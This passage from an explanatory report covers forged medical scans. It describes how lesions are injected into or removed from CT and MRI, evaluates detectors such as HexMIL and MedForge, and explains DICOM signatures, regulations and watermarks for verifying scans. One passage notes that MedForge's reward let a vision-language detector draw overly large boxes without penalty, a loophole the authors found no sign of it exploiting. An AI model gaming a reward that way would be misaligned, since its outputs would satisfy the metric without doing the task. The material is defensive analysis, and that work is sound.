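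A third choice is to label edited scans "altered". A separate output for this label would be better than adding it to the model's list of diagnoses, since a scan can contain both a real tumour and a forged one. The model could then report a nodule and also flag it as possibly forged. None of these medical studies trained a diagnostic model this way. Such a model would also face the main difficulty of dedicated detectors, which is recognising edits from a generator that was not covered in training.

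### Abstaining when a scan looks suspicious

A model can also withhold a diagnosis. In the simplest version, it reports a diagnosis only if its highest probability passes a threshold, and otherwise sends the scan to a radiologist. More elaborate versions estimate the model's uncertainty or use a second network to detect abnormal inputs. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that researchers have proposed such methods against adversarial inputs but have not evaluated them extensively in medical imaging.

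Letting a model abstain when it is uncertain works better against noise than against forgery. Noise may make the model's probabilities unstable, but a well-forged nodule looks like the nodules in the training data, so the model can be 97% certain of it. The model's uncertainty is about which diagnosis fits the image and doesn't measure whether the image was altered.

People don't abstain reliably either. In the mammogram study, none of the five breast specialists answered "unsure" for more than 6% of the images in any session, although they misjudged a much larger share.

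### Checking the scan against the patient's records

If a removal leaves no trace in the scan, only information from outside the image can reveal it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that clinical notes, medical history and earlier images would alert a radiologist to a scan that an attacker had replaced entirely, but they did not test this. A local edit is harder to catch because the rest of the anatomy still matches the patient's.

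For the injected nodule, an earlier scan is most useful if it is recent. Suppose a scan from three months ago showed clear lungs but could have missed a nodule up to 4 mm across. Growing from 4 mm to 14 mm multiplies the volume by $(14/4)^3 \approx 43$, which is about 5.4 doublings. To grow that much in 90 days, the nodule would have to double in volume about every 17 days. This would be unusually fast for a solid lung cancer, which usually takes 20 to 400 days to double. An infection could produce a lump that quickly, so the mismatch justifies a second look but doesn't prove forgery. If the earlier scan were a year old, the doubling time would be about 67 days, which is normal for a cancer, so the comparison wouldn't help detect the forgery.

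Earlier scans help more with removals. A 14 mm cancer that was visible in January should not have vanished by April without treatment. But this check fails for patients with no earlier scan, and an attacker who controls the PACS server can edit the earlier scan too. The written report of that scan may be in another system, which would make it a useful second record.

Laboratory results would seldom show whether a lung nodule on a scan is real. Blood tests can be normal in someone with early lung cancer, so a normal result doesn't show that the nodule was forged.

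For the healthy patient with the injected 14 mm nodule, the various models should respond as follows.

| Kind of model | Output it should give | Evidence on edited lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | Suspicious nodule | Tested, and usually misled |
| Adversarially trained classifier | Suspicious nodule, even if the scan also contains faint noise | Tested on noise only |
| Segmentation model | An outline of the 14 mm nodule | Tested on noise only |
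| Classifier with a separate "altered" output | Suspicious nodule, image possibly altered | Proposed |
| Abstaining classifier | Referral to a radiologist if the edit looks unusual, otherwise suspicious nodule | Proposed |
| Model that also receives earlier scans and reports | New nodule, growth too fast for most cancers, repeat the scan | Proposed |

The first three outputs describe the image correctly but could lead to a healthy person having a biopsy. The last is the most useful because it is a request for new evidence.

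## How well do detectors find altered scans?

A detector examines a finished scan and estimates how likely it is that someone has altered it. The best detectors are right more than 90% of the time on edits from generators they were trained on, but they miss more edits from unfamiliar ones. Some published scores are too high because the real and fake images in the tests also differed in ways unrelated to the forgery. Altered scans are probably so rare that even a detector with 99% accuracy could raise a hundred false alarms for every forgery it caught.

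### Four collections of fakes

Detectors learn from examples, so it matters whether they train on local edits or wholly synthetic images. A generator can leave traces anywhere in a wholly synthetic image, but a local edit may leave more than 99% of the patient's scan unchanged.

Two of the four main public datasets contain edited real scans. Zingarini and colleagues made M3DSynth by adding and removing lung nodules, and Chen and colleagues built MedForge-90K with text-guided editors.

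The other two consist mostly or entirely of whole-image fakes. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2025) introduced MedForensics, which covers six kinds of imaging, from ultrasound to microscope slides. *CTForensics* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a dataset of the same name, in which eight of the ten test generators produce whole CT slices and the other two in-paint tumours.

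| Dataset | Contents | Kind of fake | Generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3DSynth | 8,577 edited lung CT scans and their originals | Local edits | 3 |
| MedForge-90K | 30,000 real images, 30,000 lesion implants and 30,000 lesion removals in X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs | Edits of real images | 10 |
| MedForensics | 58,000 real and 58,000 fake images | Wholly synthetic | 12 |
| CTForensics | 75,990 CT slices, half of them real | Mostly wholly synthetic | 10 |

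### Searching a slice patch by patch

CT-GAN alters such a small part of a slice that a network given the whole slice learns mostly from unaltered tissue. *GAN-based medical image small region forgery detection via a two-stage cascade framework* describes a detector that works on patches of 32 by 32 pixels instead. The patch moves across the slice four pixels at a time, and at each position a small network estimates the probability that the patch contains generated tissue. These estimates form a heat map, and a second classifier uses the map's texture to classify the whole slice as altered or unaltered.

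The researchers made 3,540 edits with CT-GAN, and their detector classified 93.5% of the test slices correctly. The same network scored only 65.8% when given whole slices, and two standard networks scored 59.1% and 56.0%. Versions of the detector trained separately for each kind of edit scored 96.7% on removals and 90.0% on injections. The radiologists in the CT-GAN trial had more trouble with removals, so the detector was probably using traces that people don't see.

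The 93.5% is probably an overestimate. Each edit supplied five neighbouring slices, and the researchers divided the slices between training and testing at random, so the network had often trained on a near copy of a test slice.

They also ran the detector on eight complete scans. They counted an edit as found if the detector flagged nine of ten consecutive slices around it, which is sensible because CT-GAN always edits a block of slices. By their count the detector found every edit, but the reported results are inconsistent. In a scan with two injected nodules, it flagged 15 altered slices, but finding both nodules would require 18 unless they shared slices. Another scan had three injected nodules, but the table lists two as found and none as missed.

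Only two of the eight scans were unaltered. The detector wrongly flagged one of their 658 slices, but two patients are too few to estimate how often it would raise a false alarm. Its mistakes were often on folds of clothing or calcified muscle, which a doctor could quickly dismiss.

Whole-image fakes were much easier to detect. After training on slices that a CycleGAN had entirely redrawn, the detector correctly classified 99.8% of real and redrawn slices. The researchers say it did less well on images from generators outside its training set, but they give no figures.

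### HexMIL and unfamiliar generators

Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues (2026), in *HexMIL*, tested the harder case, in which a detector trains on one generator's edits and then has to find another's. HexMIL cuts each CT slice into overlapping patches 64 pixels wide, and a network converts patch $n$ of slice $k$ into a list of numbers, $h_{k,n}$. The software then combines the patches into a description of the slice, $\phi_k$, and combines 32 slices into a description of the block, $\psi$. Leaving out a term that records each slice's position, the two steps are

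$$\phi_k = \sum_n \alpha_{k,n}\, h_{k,n} \qquad\qquad \psi = \sum_k \beta_k\, \phi_k$$

The weights $\alpha$ add up to 1 within a slice, and the weights $\beta$ add up to 1 across the block. A final layer uses $\psi$ to estimate the probability of tampering, and the scan's score is the highest estimate for any block.

Training gives the most informative patches and slices the largest weights. The product $\beta_k \alpha_{k,n}$ therefore measures how much each patch contributed to the decision, and the software marks the region where the product is largest.

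In its first training stage, HexMIL learns from single slices, which are labelled using the recorded position of the edited nodule. The second stage learns only from scan-level labels, "altered" or "not altered", which is how Pontorno and colleagues describe HexMIL as a whole. Training therefore requires knowing which slices contain the edit, though nobody has to outline it.

The table gives HexMIL's AUC, as a percentage, for generators it had not trained on.

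| Trained on | Tested on pix2pix | Tested on CycleGAN | Tested on diffusion | Tested on CT-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pix2pix | – | 91.6% | 99.3% | 88.4% |
| CycleGAN | 97.1% | – | 98.3% | 94.2% |
| Diffusion | 98.7% | 90.1% | – | 90.5% |
| CT-GAN | 85.1% | 86.4% | 84.2% | – |

One detector that Pontorno and colleagues trained averaged 92.0%, compared with 82.9% for the best of the others they trained on the same scans. Networks that processed whole 3D scans reached at most 72.9%, presumably because the edits took up so little of each scan.

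The first three generators all come from M3DSynth and share its processing steps. HexMIL's AUC averaged 95.9% when it was trained and tested within M3DSynth, but 88.1% when either the training or the test edits came from the separate CT-GAN dataset. This gap suggests that detectors partly learn the shared processing, so 88% is probably the better estimate of how well they would detect edits made with a forger's own software.

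Even 88% may overestimate how well a detector would do in a hospital. All the scans in both datasets come from one public collection of lung CT, and Pontorno and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested HexMIL on other hospitals' scans, other parts of the body or MRI. An AUC also doesn't show how many forgeries a detector would catch at a false alarm rate that staff could tolerate.

HexMIL marked the altered regions roughly correctly. Researchers usually score such regions by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the marked and true regions divided by the total area they cover. On unfamiliar generators, HexMIL's IoU averaged 0.42, and the point it weighted most heavily fell inside the edit 70.6% of the time. A variant that mixed information between patches detected edits slightly better, with an AUC of 93.5%, but the regions it marked barely overlapped the true ones, with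 an IoU of 0.016.

### Back-in-Time Diffusion needs no fakes

A defender may have no examples from a new generator. Back-in-Time Diffusion, which Grabovski, Mirsky and colleagues published in 2025, needs none. It uses a diffusion model to apply a single denoising step to the suspect scan $x$. If the result is $\hat{x}$, the residual is

$$r = \lvert x - \hat{x} \rvert$$

The residual is whatever the model removed as noise. A scanner leaves its own background noise in a real image, and generated tissue disturbs that noise. The method looks for this disturbance in the residual, so it can score a scan and point to a region. It has been applied to CT and MRI.

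Pontorno and colleagues write that the method works well for injected tumours but less well for removals, because in-painted healthy tissue closely resembles real healthy tissue. But they did not include the method in their comparison, and the patch detector was better at detecting removals than injections. A method that needs no fakes must still be tested on many kinds of genuine scan, because an unusual scanner might also produce residuals that look suspicious.

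### MedForge names a region first

Chen and colleagues trained a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters as a detector, using MedForge-90K. It outputs the coordinates of a suspicious region, then an explanation, then a verdict. This order is meant to keep the model from producing a verdict first and then generating reasons to fit it.

Training had two stages. In the first, the model copied 50,000 worked examples, whose regions came from subtracting each original from its edited version. In the second, it produced several answers for each of 10,000 further images and received a reward for each answer. Part of the reward depended on coverage, the share of the true region $M$ that lay inside the model's box $\hat{M}$:

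$$C = \frac{|M \cap \hat{M}|}{|M|}$$

A correct verdict earned 4 points and a wrong one lost 4, while good coverage earned at most 0.25.

On 30,000 test images, a third of them real, the detector averaged 99.2% accuracy. It missed 140 of the 20,000 edited images, mostly brain tumours on MRI, and wrongly flagged 89 of the 10,000 real ones, including 55 healthy retinal photographs.

Gemini 3 Pro, Google's general-purpose model from late 2025, averaged 69.2% when given written hints about what to look for. The comparison is a little unfair to it, because Chen and colleagues had used Gemini models to check the quality of edits while building the dataset, which helped refine the process that produced the fakes.

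**Editors held out of training.** Chen and colleagues also trained a version of the detector on data without edits from four of the ten editors: Nano-Banana, GPT-Image, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and an in-painting version of Stable Diffusion XL. Its average accuracy was still 93.9%, but this average does not show how many edits it missed.

The 93.9% is the mean of three accuracies that overlap. One covers all the test images, another covers implants and real images, and the third covers removals and real images. If $r$ is the share of real images that the detector accepted, and $i$ and $m$ are the shares of implants and removals that it caught, then

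$$\frac{r+i+m}{3} = 92.9\% \qquad \frac{r+i}{2} = 94.9\% \qquad \frac{r+m}{2} = 94.1\%$$

Solving these gives about 99.3% for real images, 90.5% for implants and 88.9% for removals. The detector therefore caught just under 90% of all edits.

Those edits still included work by the six editors it had trained on, and each editor had made about a tenth of the total. Suppose it went on catching 99.3% of the edits by the familiar six, as the full version did. Its detection rate $h$ for the four new editors then follows from

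$$0.6 \times 99.3\% + 0.4 \times h = 89.7\%$$

which makes $h$ about 75%. Chen and colleagues do not report this figure, and it depends on the assumption about the familiar editors, but it is a much better estimate of how the detector would handle a new product than 93.9% is.

The same arithmetic applies to a version of the detector trained without any implants, which caught about 87% of them. Much of what it learned from removals therefore carried over to implants. Gemini 3 Pro caught about 72% of implants and only half of the removals, and it wrongly flagged about a fifth of the real images.

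**A region that is often too loose.** The detector's IoU averaged only 0.31 on the edits it caught, and in half of those cases it was about 0.25 or less. The coverage reward may be partly to blame, because a box that is too large loses nothing. If the true region is 100 pixels square and the model draws a 200-pixel square around it, the coverage is perfect but the IoU is

$$\frac{100^2}{200^2} = 0.25$$

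Chen and colleagues found no sign that the model was systematically exploiting this, but they acknowledge that the reward allows it. Adding the reward raised the average IoU only from 0.29 to 0.31.

Naming a region did not make the detector's verdict more accurate, as a version that gave only a verdict scored 99.4%. It did improve the explanations, and when Chen and colleagues left the regions out, an AI judge's score for them fell from 90.2% to 53.9%. Two people trained in medical image annotation rated the full model's explanations at 72.7%, higher than those of other specialised detectors but lower than those of two general-purpose models, which were little better than guessing at finding forgeries.

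The real and edited images may not have been processed in the same way. Chen and colleagues resized and padded the originals to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels before editing, but their paper does not state what size or file format the editors returned, or whether all the images ended up with the same encoding. If the edited images were compressed differently from the real ones, for example, the detector could have separated them without using any information from the lesions.

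Matching the files would not entirely remove the problem, because all the fakes in the dataset, and none of the real images, have passed through an image editor. General-purpose editors tend to alter more than the lesion, so the detector may have learned to recognise any image that one of them has processed. Consistent with this, it caught 99.8% of edits that covered at least 8% of the image and 99.5% of smaller ones. A detector that depended on the lesion should miss distinctly more of the small edits.

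A simple control would be to run real images through the same editors with an instruction to change nothing. If the detector flagged those too, it would be detecting the use of the editor. Such a detector could still be useful, since hospitals have no reason to run scans through Nano-Banana. But it would help less against CT-GAN, which leaves the rest of the scan unchanged, and it might flag genuine scans that a hospital had cleaned up with AI software.

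Another concern is that Chen and colleagues split the images into training and test sets at random and do not mention keeping all images from one patient, or all edits of one original, in the same set. Most of the ten editors produced almost exactly the same number of edits, which suggests that all ten worked on the same few thousand originals. In that case, the detector would have trained on other edits of nearly every scan in the test set.

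Chen and colleagues tested the detector on four outside datasets, where it scored between 90.7% and 99.6%. The highest score was on *Med-Banana*, which includes edits by Nano-Banana, one of the editors in the training set. Two of the others contained only synthetic images, so Chen and colleagues added real chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. The detector scored 94.6% and 92.3% on those two, but the real chest X-rays in its training set had also come from MIMIC-CXR.

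### Wholly synthetic images, and experts against detectors

The MedForensics detector starts from CLIP, a network trained to match 400 million pictures with their captions. Li and colleagues added small trainable modules that pick out texture and noise. At test time, the detector also compares each image with a small bank of labelled examples. A defender can add fakes from a new generator to this bank without retraining the network.

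The MedForensics detector classified 91.6% of the images correctly, ranging from 83.4% on X-rays to 98.9% on ultrasound. Seven existing detectors, trained on the same images, averaged between 60.5% and 71.8%. All the detectors had trained on fakes from the generators used in this test. On retinal images from a generator it had not trained on, the MedForensics detector scored 86.6%, which rose to 88.7% after a few examples were added to its bank of stored examples.

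Li and colleagues also compared it with three specialists, who judged 50 real and 50 synthetic images of each type in their own field.

| Images | Specialist | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound, MRI, CT and X-ray | Radiologist, 72.3% | 89.8% |
| Microscope slides | Pathologist, 74.1% | 95.8% |
| Endoscopy | Gastroenterologist, 68.5% | 92.0% |

The detector easily outperformed the specialists, but it had trained on tens of thousands of images from the same generators, and the paper mentions no practice for the specialists. Only one specialist represented each field, and the dataset's images are just 256 pixels square, which hides detail a doctor would normally use. A person who judges 100 images cannot score 74.1% or 68.5%, so the researchers must have averaged several rounds or used different numbers of images. More importantly for tampering, none of the fakes was a local edit, so the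 comparison is weak evidence of whether a detector or a specialist would be better at finding one forged nodule.

Li and colleagues set the CTForensics detector a stricter test of generalisation by training it on fakes from a single generator, HA-GAN, and testing it on HA-GAN and nine others. The detector combines three sizes of each slice and checks for irregularities in both the pixels and the spatial frequencies, the image's mixture of coarse and fine patterns. Accuracy averaged 96.0% over the ten generators, but was lower on MedSyn (80.8%), which makes whole slices from text, and on the two in-painting methods, CT-GAN (89.8%) and Stable Diffusion (91.1%).

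The detector had seen only whole-image fakes, so its 90% result on in-painted tumours is surprising, and it may come from how the dataset was built. All the real slices come from one collection, CT-RATE, but the in-painted slices come from the test set for Back-in-Time Diffusion, so a detector could separate the two by differences between hospitals, scanners or file conversion. The detector also shrinks every image to 128 by 128 pixels, which would reduce a 32-pixel edit in a full-size slice to 8 pixels. A better test would use the same scans before editing as the real images. Until someone does this, the 90% should not count as evidence that the detector can find local edits.

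The detector gave nearly all the MedSyn fakes higher scores than the real slices, yet it misclassified almost a fifth of the images because its fixed cut-off between "real" and "fake" was wrong for that generator. A hospital would have to choose a cut-off without knowing which generator a forger would use.

### Scanner traces in MRI

Raciti, Guarnera and colleagues (2026), in *The K-Space Signature*, look for traces that an MRI scanner leaves across the whole image. They first convert a 3D brain scan into spatial frequencies with a Fourier transform. If $\hat{V}$ is the result, they calculate

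$$P = \ln(1 + |\hat{V}|^2) \qquad\qquad \text{signature} = P - P_{\text{average}}$$

$P_{\text{average}}$ is the mean of $P$ over the real training scans. All brains have much the same overall structure, so subtracting the mean removes most of the shared anatomy and leaves scanner noise, processing effects and any marks of a generator. A network then classifies the signature as real or synthetic.

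The signatures contain information about the scanner. Two GE scanner models had almost identical average signatures, with a similarity of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, and two Siemens models scored 0.96. GE and Siemens signatures were strongly opposed, at about −0.75. The synthetic scans resembled Siemens scans, with similarities between 0.67 and 0.84, probably because their generators had learned from many Siemens images. A generator can therefore reproduce some of a scanner's traces, so a convincing scanner signature does not prove that a scan is genuine.

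The detector was more than 99% accurate on scans from familiar scanners. Raciti and colleagues then set a harder test, training it on real scans from one manufacturer and fakes from one generator, and testing it with 120 real scans from three scanner models not in its training data. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 93%, but the AUC was only between 68% and 79%. Accuracy can look better than AUC when one class greatly outnumbers the other, because a detector that nearly always gives the more common answer will usually be right. The AUC is more informative here, and it means that the detector often could not tell a synthetic scan from a real one made by an unfamiliar machine. A hospital that bought a new scanner might therefore find its real scans flagged as synthetic.

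All the fakes that Raciti and colleagues tested were wholly synthetic. A Fourier transform spreads every part of the scan over all the frequencies, so a small edit would change the signature only faintly. An edit the size of CT-GAN's 16-voxel cube would alter 4,096 of the roughly 7 million voxels in a standard brain volume, or 0.06%. The method may help detect wholly synthetic scans, but the study provides no evidence that it could detect a forged tumour in a real one.

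### Compression, noise and deliberate attacks

Compression, smoothing and other routine changes that weaken protective perturbations can also weaken the faint traces that detectors rely on. Li and colleagues tested the CTForensics detector under four such changes. Its accuracy was 96.0% on clean images and stayed the same with JPEG compression or blurring, but fell to 94.7% with cropping and 93.4% with added noise.

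The tests applied each change to only half of the images, however, so the averages understate its effect. If the clean half still scored 96.0%, the noisy half must have scored about 90.8%. The training images included compressed and blurred examples but none with added noise, which probably explains the difference. The results also aren't given separately for the two in-painting methods. The main experiments on HexMIL and MedForge included no compression.

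A forger could also add a calculated perturbation to a forged scan so that the detector classifies it as unaltered. Adversarial training suits detectors better than diagnostic models in this case, because "altered" is the correct label for a forged scan with or without the perturbation.

*Enhancing tumor deepfake detection in MRI scans using adversarial feature fusion ensembles* (Ali, Basha and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector trained in this way. It combines features from a standard image network with measurements of edges and texture, and two classifiers vote on the result. The dataset had 774 real brain MRI scans and 604 with an added or removed tumour, although the paper elsewhere gives the second number as 654. The detector misclassified 17 of 207 test scans, an accuracy of 91.8%.

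Ali and colleagues also report an AUC of about 0.80, which cannot describe the same results. The detector caught 83 of 91 altered scans and wrongly flagged 9 of 116 real ones, or 91.2% and 7.8%. As the cut-off becomes more lenient, a detector can only catch more forgeries, so its AUC must be at least

$$0.912 \times (1 - 0.078) \approx 0.84$$

At least one of the reported results must therefore be wrong, or come from a different run. The main text also gives no accuracy on adversarially altered scans, so it does not show whether the training achieved its purpose. The software smooths every scan before classifying it, which removes some of the fine noise that other detectors use.

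### When almost every scan is genuine

In most of these tests at least half the images were fake, and two thirds were in MedForge's test. In a hospital almost none would be, so a detector that scores well on these tests could still raise mostly false alarms there.

Suppose that 100 scans in a million are altered. A detector with 99% sensitivity catches 99 of them. If it also has 99% specificity, it correctly accepts 99% of the 999,900 genuine scans and wrongly flags the other 9,999. The chance that a flagged scan is really altered is then

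$$\frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 1\%$$

Checking the false alarms would take more than 800 hours at five minutes each. The checker would also need a better method than looking at the image again, because radiologists do not recognise forgeries reliably enough to tell whether an alarm is false.

MedForge wrongly flagged 0.89% of real images, which would mean about 8,900 false alarms in a million real scans. The rate was 2.4% for healthy retinal photographs, so a screening programme that took a million of them would have about 24,000 false alarms to investigate.

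Long CT scans make the problem worse for any detector that judges one slice at a time. If it wrongly flagged 1% of slices, and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 600-slice scan would be

$$1 - 0.99^{600} \approx 99.8\%$$

Errors in neighbouring slices are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but a rule such as requiring nine flagged slices out of ten is still necessary. HexMIL has the same problem to a lesser degree, because it takes the highest score from about 19 blocks in a scan of that length.

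For half of its alarms to be correct, a detector that caught 99 of the 100 forgeries could flag only 99 genuine scans in a million, or about one in 10,000. Showing with 95% confidence that its false alarm rate was below that level would take a trial of about 30,000 genuine scans, even if the detector flagged none of them. None of the tests above used that many real images, and a convincing trial would also need scans from many hospitals and machines.

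Requiring two detectors to agree before flagging a scan would help if their errors were independent. Two such detectors, each 99% accurate, would together catch 98 of the 100 forgeries and wrongly flag about 100 genuine scans. But an unfamiliar scanner or a new kind of image processing could easily cause errors in both.

Using a detector makes more sense where forgery is more common. The next table keeps sensitivity and specificity at 99% and varies only the share of altered scans.

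| Altered scans per million | Forgeries caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 9,000 | 92% |

An insurer that already had reason to suspect a clinic might fall near the bottom of the table, where an alarm would justify asking for the original file. A hospital that screened every scan would probably fall at the top of the table or above it, given the lack of confirmed cases.

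## How can a hospital verify that a scan is unchanged?

A hospital can digitally sign each scan soon after the scanner makes it and check the signature whenever someone opens the scan. Unlike a detector, a signature check works equally well however convincing the forgery looks. It shows only whether the signed data have changed since signing. DICOM supports signatures, but in 2019 Mirsky and colleagues had not seen any in use.

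### How a signature reveals a changed pixel

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, called a digest. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 256-bit digest. The same file always gives the same digest, but changing one voxel by one unit changes about half the digest's bits. The chance that an altered file accidentally keeps its old digest is about 1 in $2^{256}$.

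A digest stored beside the scan gives little protection by itself, because an attacker who edits the scan can calculate a new digest and replace the old one. A digital signature prevents this by combining the digest with a secret number. In the RSA method, the scanner holds a private key $d$, and anyone may know the public key, which consists of $n$ and $e$. To sign a digest $h$, the scanner calculates

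$$s = h^d \bmod n$$

where "mod $n$" means the remainder after dividing by $n$. The viewing software checks the signature $s$ by testing whether

$$s^e \bmod n = h$$

If $n = 33$, $e = 3$, $d = 7$ and the scan's digest is 4, the signature is the remainder when $4^7 = 16{,}384$ is divided by 33, which is 16. The viewer calculates $16^3 = 4{,}096$, which leaves a remainder of 4. This matches the digest, so the check succeeds. If someone edits the scan and its digest becomes 9, the signature still gives 4, so the check fails.

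The attacker would need $d$ to sign the new digest. Anyone can work out $d$ when $n$ is 33, but a modern key makes this impractical by using an $n$ more than 900 digits long. Real systems also pad the digest before signing it.

### What a DICOM signature covers

Each item in a DICOM file, such as the patient's name, is a labelled data element. DICOM's *Update digital signatures and hash algorithms* (2025), a proposed revision of the standard, describes how software calculates a digest of chosen elements and signs it. The file contains the signature, a list of the signed elements and the signer's certificate, which links a public key to its owner.

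The digest also covers the recorded signing time, so nobody can change that time without breaking the signature. But the time comes from the signer's own system. For independent proof, the software can send the signature to an outside service that returns a certified timestamp. For old scans, the timestamp can show that the certificate was still valid when the scanner used it.

DICOM (2024) defines a Creator signature, which comes from the equipment that made the file. Software can use it to verify that the pixels have not changed since the file was created. The signature must cover the pixels, the details of the equipment and the identification numbers of the study, series and image.

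A technician or physician who approves an image can add an Authorization signature, which shows that the pixels are the same ones that person saw. DICOM (2026) lets each site decide how to identify the signer, for instance by a login or smart card. If an attacker adds a tumour before the image is approved, the signature will be valid for the forged image.

The patient's name is not among the fields that a Creator signature must cover. If a signature covers only the required fields, someone could put a healthy patient's name on a cancer patient's scan and the signature would remain valid, although the study number might no longer match the hospital's records. Manufacturers may include the name, but then correcting a spelling mistake in it would invalidate the signature.

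Signatures can also fail to reveal missing slices. CT scanners commonly store each slice as a separate file with its own signature, so deleting a few slices leaves the other signatures valid. DICOM allows a document to list a study's images with their signatures or digests. If someone signs that list, the hospital can check the scan against it to detect a missing slice.

A scan can have a complete set of valid signatures even if the scanner malfunctioned, the wrong patient was scanned, or the private key was no longer secret. Service or installation engineers typically set up the key, and anyone who copies it can sign forgeries. An attacker who controls the scanner's workstation may also be able to alter the scan before the software signs it.

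### A signed scan altered in the archive

Suppose a scanner makes a 600-slice lung scan of a healthy patient and signs each slice. An attacker with write access to the PACS server then adds a 14 mm nodule, which changes 20 slices, before a radiologist opens the scan.

A viewer that checks signatures recalculates all 600 digests and finds that 20 don't match. It can identify those slices, but not which part of each slice changed. The hospital can then look for an intact copy on the scanner's workstation or in a backup, and check that copy's signatures. If no intact copy remains, the patient needs another scan.

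If the viewer never checks the signatures, the radiologist sees a fake tumour and no warning, and the patient could have a biopsy as a result. The original signatures would still help an investigator find the 20 altered slices months later, but that would be too late to prevent the misdiagnosis.

Whether a checking viewer raises the alarm depends on what signatures the altered slices carry.

| Signatures on the altered slices | What the viewer should find |
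|---|---|
| The scanner's original signatures | The digests don't match |
| None | Nothing to check, so it warns only if the hospital requires signatures |
| New ones made with an unknown key | The digests match, but the signer isn't one of the hospital's scanners |
| New ones made with the archive's own key | Everything matches |

Because signing is optional, an unsigned scan is not suspicious unless the hospital has made a rule that its scanners must sign everything.

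An archive may have its own signing key because software sometimes changes a file's format in harmless ways that break signatures. Under one set of rules in DICOM (2026), a system validates incoming signatures "wherever possible". Before sending a scan on, it removes any signatures that reformatting may have broken and signs the data it was able to verify on arrival. The radiologist's viewer then has to rely on the archive, which the attacker controls in this case. A stricter set of DICOM rules requires the archive to pass on every value bit for bit, including the original signatures. The stricter rules are the better choice for a hospital worried about tampering in its archive.

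It should also cause fewer false alarms. Repackaging compressed pixel data can invalidate a signature even when the image stays the same. If this happened to one scan in 1,000, a million scans would produce 1,000 false alarms, compared with 100 forgeries in the earlier detector example. Staff could resolve each false alarm by comparing the file with an intact original, if the hospital had kept one.

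### What hospitals actually use

In their authorised hospital test, Mirsky and colleagues scanned a medical dummy and monitored the images as they crossed the internal network. The scanner's system sent the images twice, first to a web viewing service without encryption, then to the PACS server over TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. The second copy was also readable. Mirsky and colleagues don't explain why, but it may be because TLS 1.2 can be set to authenticate data without encrypting them.

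Mirsky and colleagues advised hospitals to enable DICOM signatures, which some suppliers offered, and to make sure that radiologists' viewers verify them. A PACS supplier with over 2,000 installations told the researchers that its hospitals did not enable encryption because it was "not common practice". Some PACS products did not support encryption at all.

Properly configured transport encryption would stop an intruder on the network from reading scans or altering them unnoticed. It would not have helped in the archive case above, because it ends when the server receives the scan, whereas a signature stays with the file.

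This evidence comes from one hospital and one supplier, and practice may have improved since 2019. The technology was available by 2020, when *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* (Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer, 2020) listed transport security and digital signatures among the building blocks of a secure PACS. A hospital can check a product's conformance statement, where, under DICOM, the manufacturer should list the signature profiles it supports or write "N/A".

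The current edition of DICOM still allows signatures to use the dated hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, for which researchers have constructed pairs of different files with the same digest. This weakness is less serious for a stored scan, because the attacker has to prepare both files before the signing. Nobody has a practical way to make a different file that matches the digest of a scan the scanner has already signed.

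*Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) proposes new signature profiles without MD5 and SHA-1. The draft, which DICOM's security working group first presented in March 2026, requires RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits and adds signatures based on elliptic curves, which can use shorter keys. It leaves open how to prepare for quantum computers, and equipment still doesn't have to sign anything.

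### What the rules require

In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule requires hospitals and insurers to protect the electronic health data they hold from improper alteration. But it treats encryption as "addressable", so an organisation can use a reasonable alternative if it records why. Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* explains that a proposed revision would remove the addressable category and expand the encryption requirements.

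The government published that proposal in January 2025. It has since moved the expected date for final action from May 2026 to July 2027, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) cautions that such dates are only projections, and Clark Hill thinks the health department may be considering a narrower rule.

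A law passed in 2022 requires manufacturers of "cyber devices", broadly those with software that can connect to the internet, to show reasonable assurance that their products are secure before selling them (Hogan Lovells, *FDA finalizes cyber device select updates guidance*). FDA's current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), has sections on cryptography and on the integrity of code and data. Its recommendations are not binding and concern what manufacturers submit for review, so they don't oblige a hospital to turn on signing in a scanner it already owns.

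In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation requires hospitals to take security measures that suit the risk, including the risk of unlawful alteration, and mentions encryption as one option. Zhang and colleagues list this regulation among their reasons for updating DICOM. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to take information security into account when they develop software, and to specify the IT security measures the software needs. Neither regulation specifically requires signatures on scans.

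### Marks hidden in the pixels

Exporting a slice as an ordinary picture removes its DICOM signature, and insurers often receive scans in that form. A watermark is a faint signal in the pixels, so it doesn't depend on the rest of the file.

A fragile watermark breaks when anyone edits the image. In a simple version, software divides a slice into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. For each block, it uses a secret key to calculate a 64-bit check value from the block's position and all but the lowest bit of each pixel. It then stores the check value in the lowest bits, one per pixel. This changes each pixel by at most one unit, which on CT is usually 1 Hounsfield unit. An edited block has a 1 in $2^{64}$ chance of passing, so the check can locate a forged nodule to within a few pixels. But lossy compression also breaks the watermark nearly everywhere, and so does converting a CT slice to the 256 grey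 levels of an ordinary picture.

A reversible watermark also lets the viewer restore the original pixels before anyone reads the scan. One method hides a bit in the difference between two neighbouring pixels. Suppose their values are 206 and 201, which gives a difference of 5 and an average of 203 after rounding down. To hide a 1, the software doubles the difference and adds 1, making 11, and spreads the pixels around the same average:

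$$(206,\ 201) \;\rightarrow\; (209,\ 198)$$

The viewer finds a difference of 11, reads its last binary digit, 1, as the hidden bit, then subtracts that 1 and halves the result to recover the original difference of 5. Together with the average of 203, this restores the original values of 206 and 201 exactly. Software that can't decode the watermark will show and measure the changed values, and lossy compression makes exact recovery impossible.

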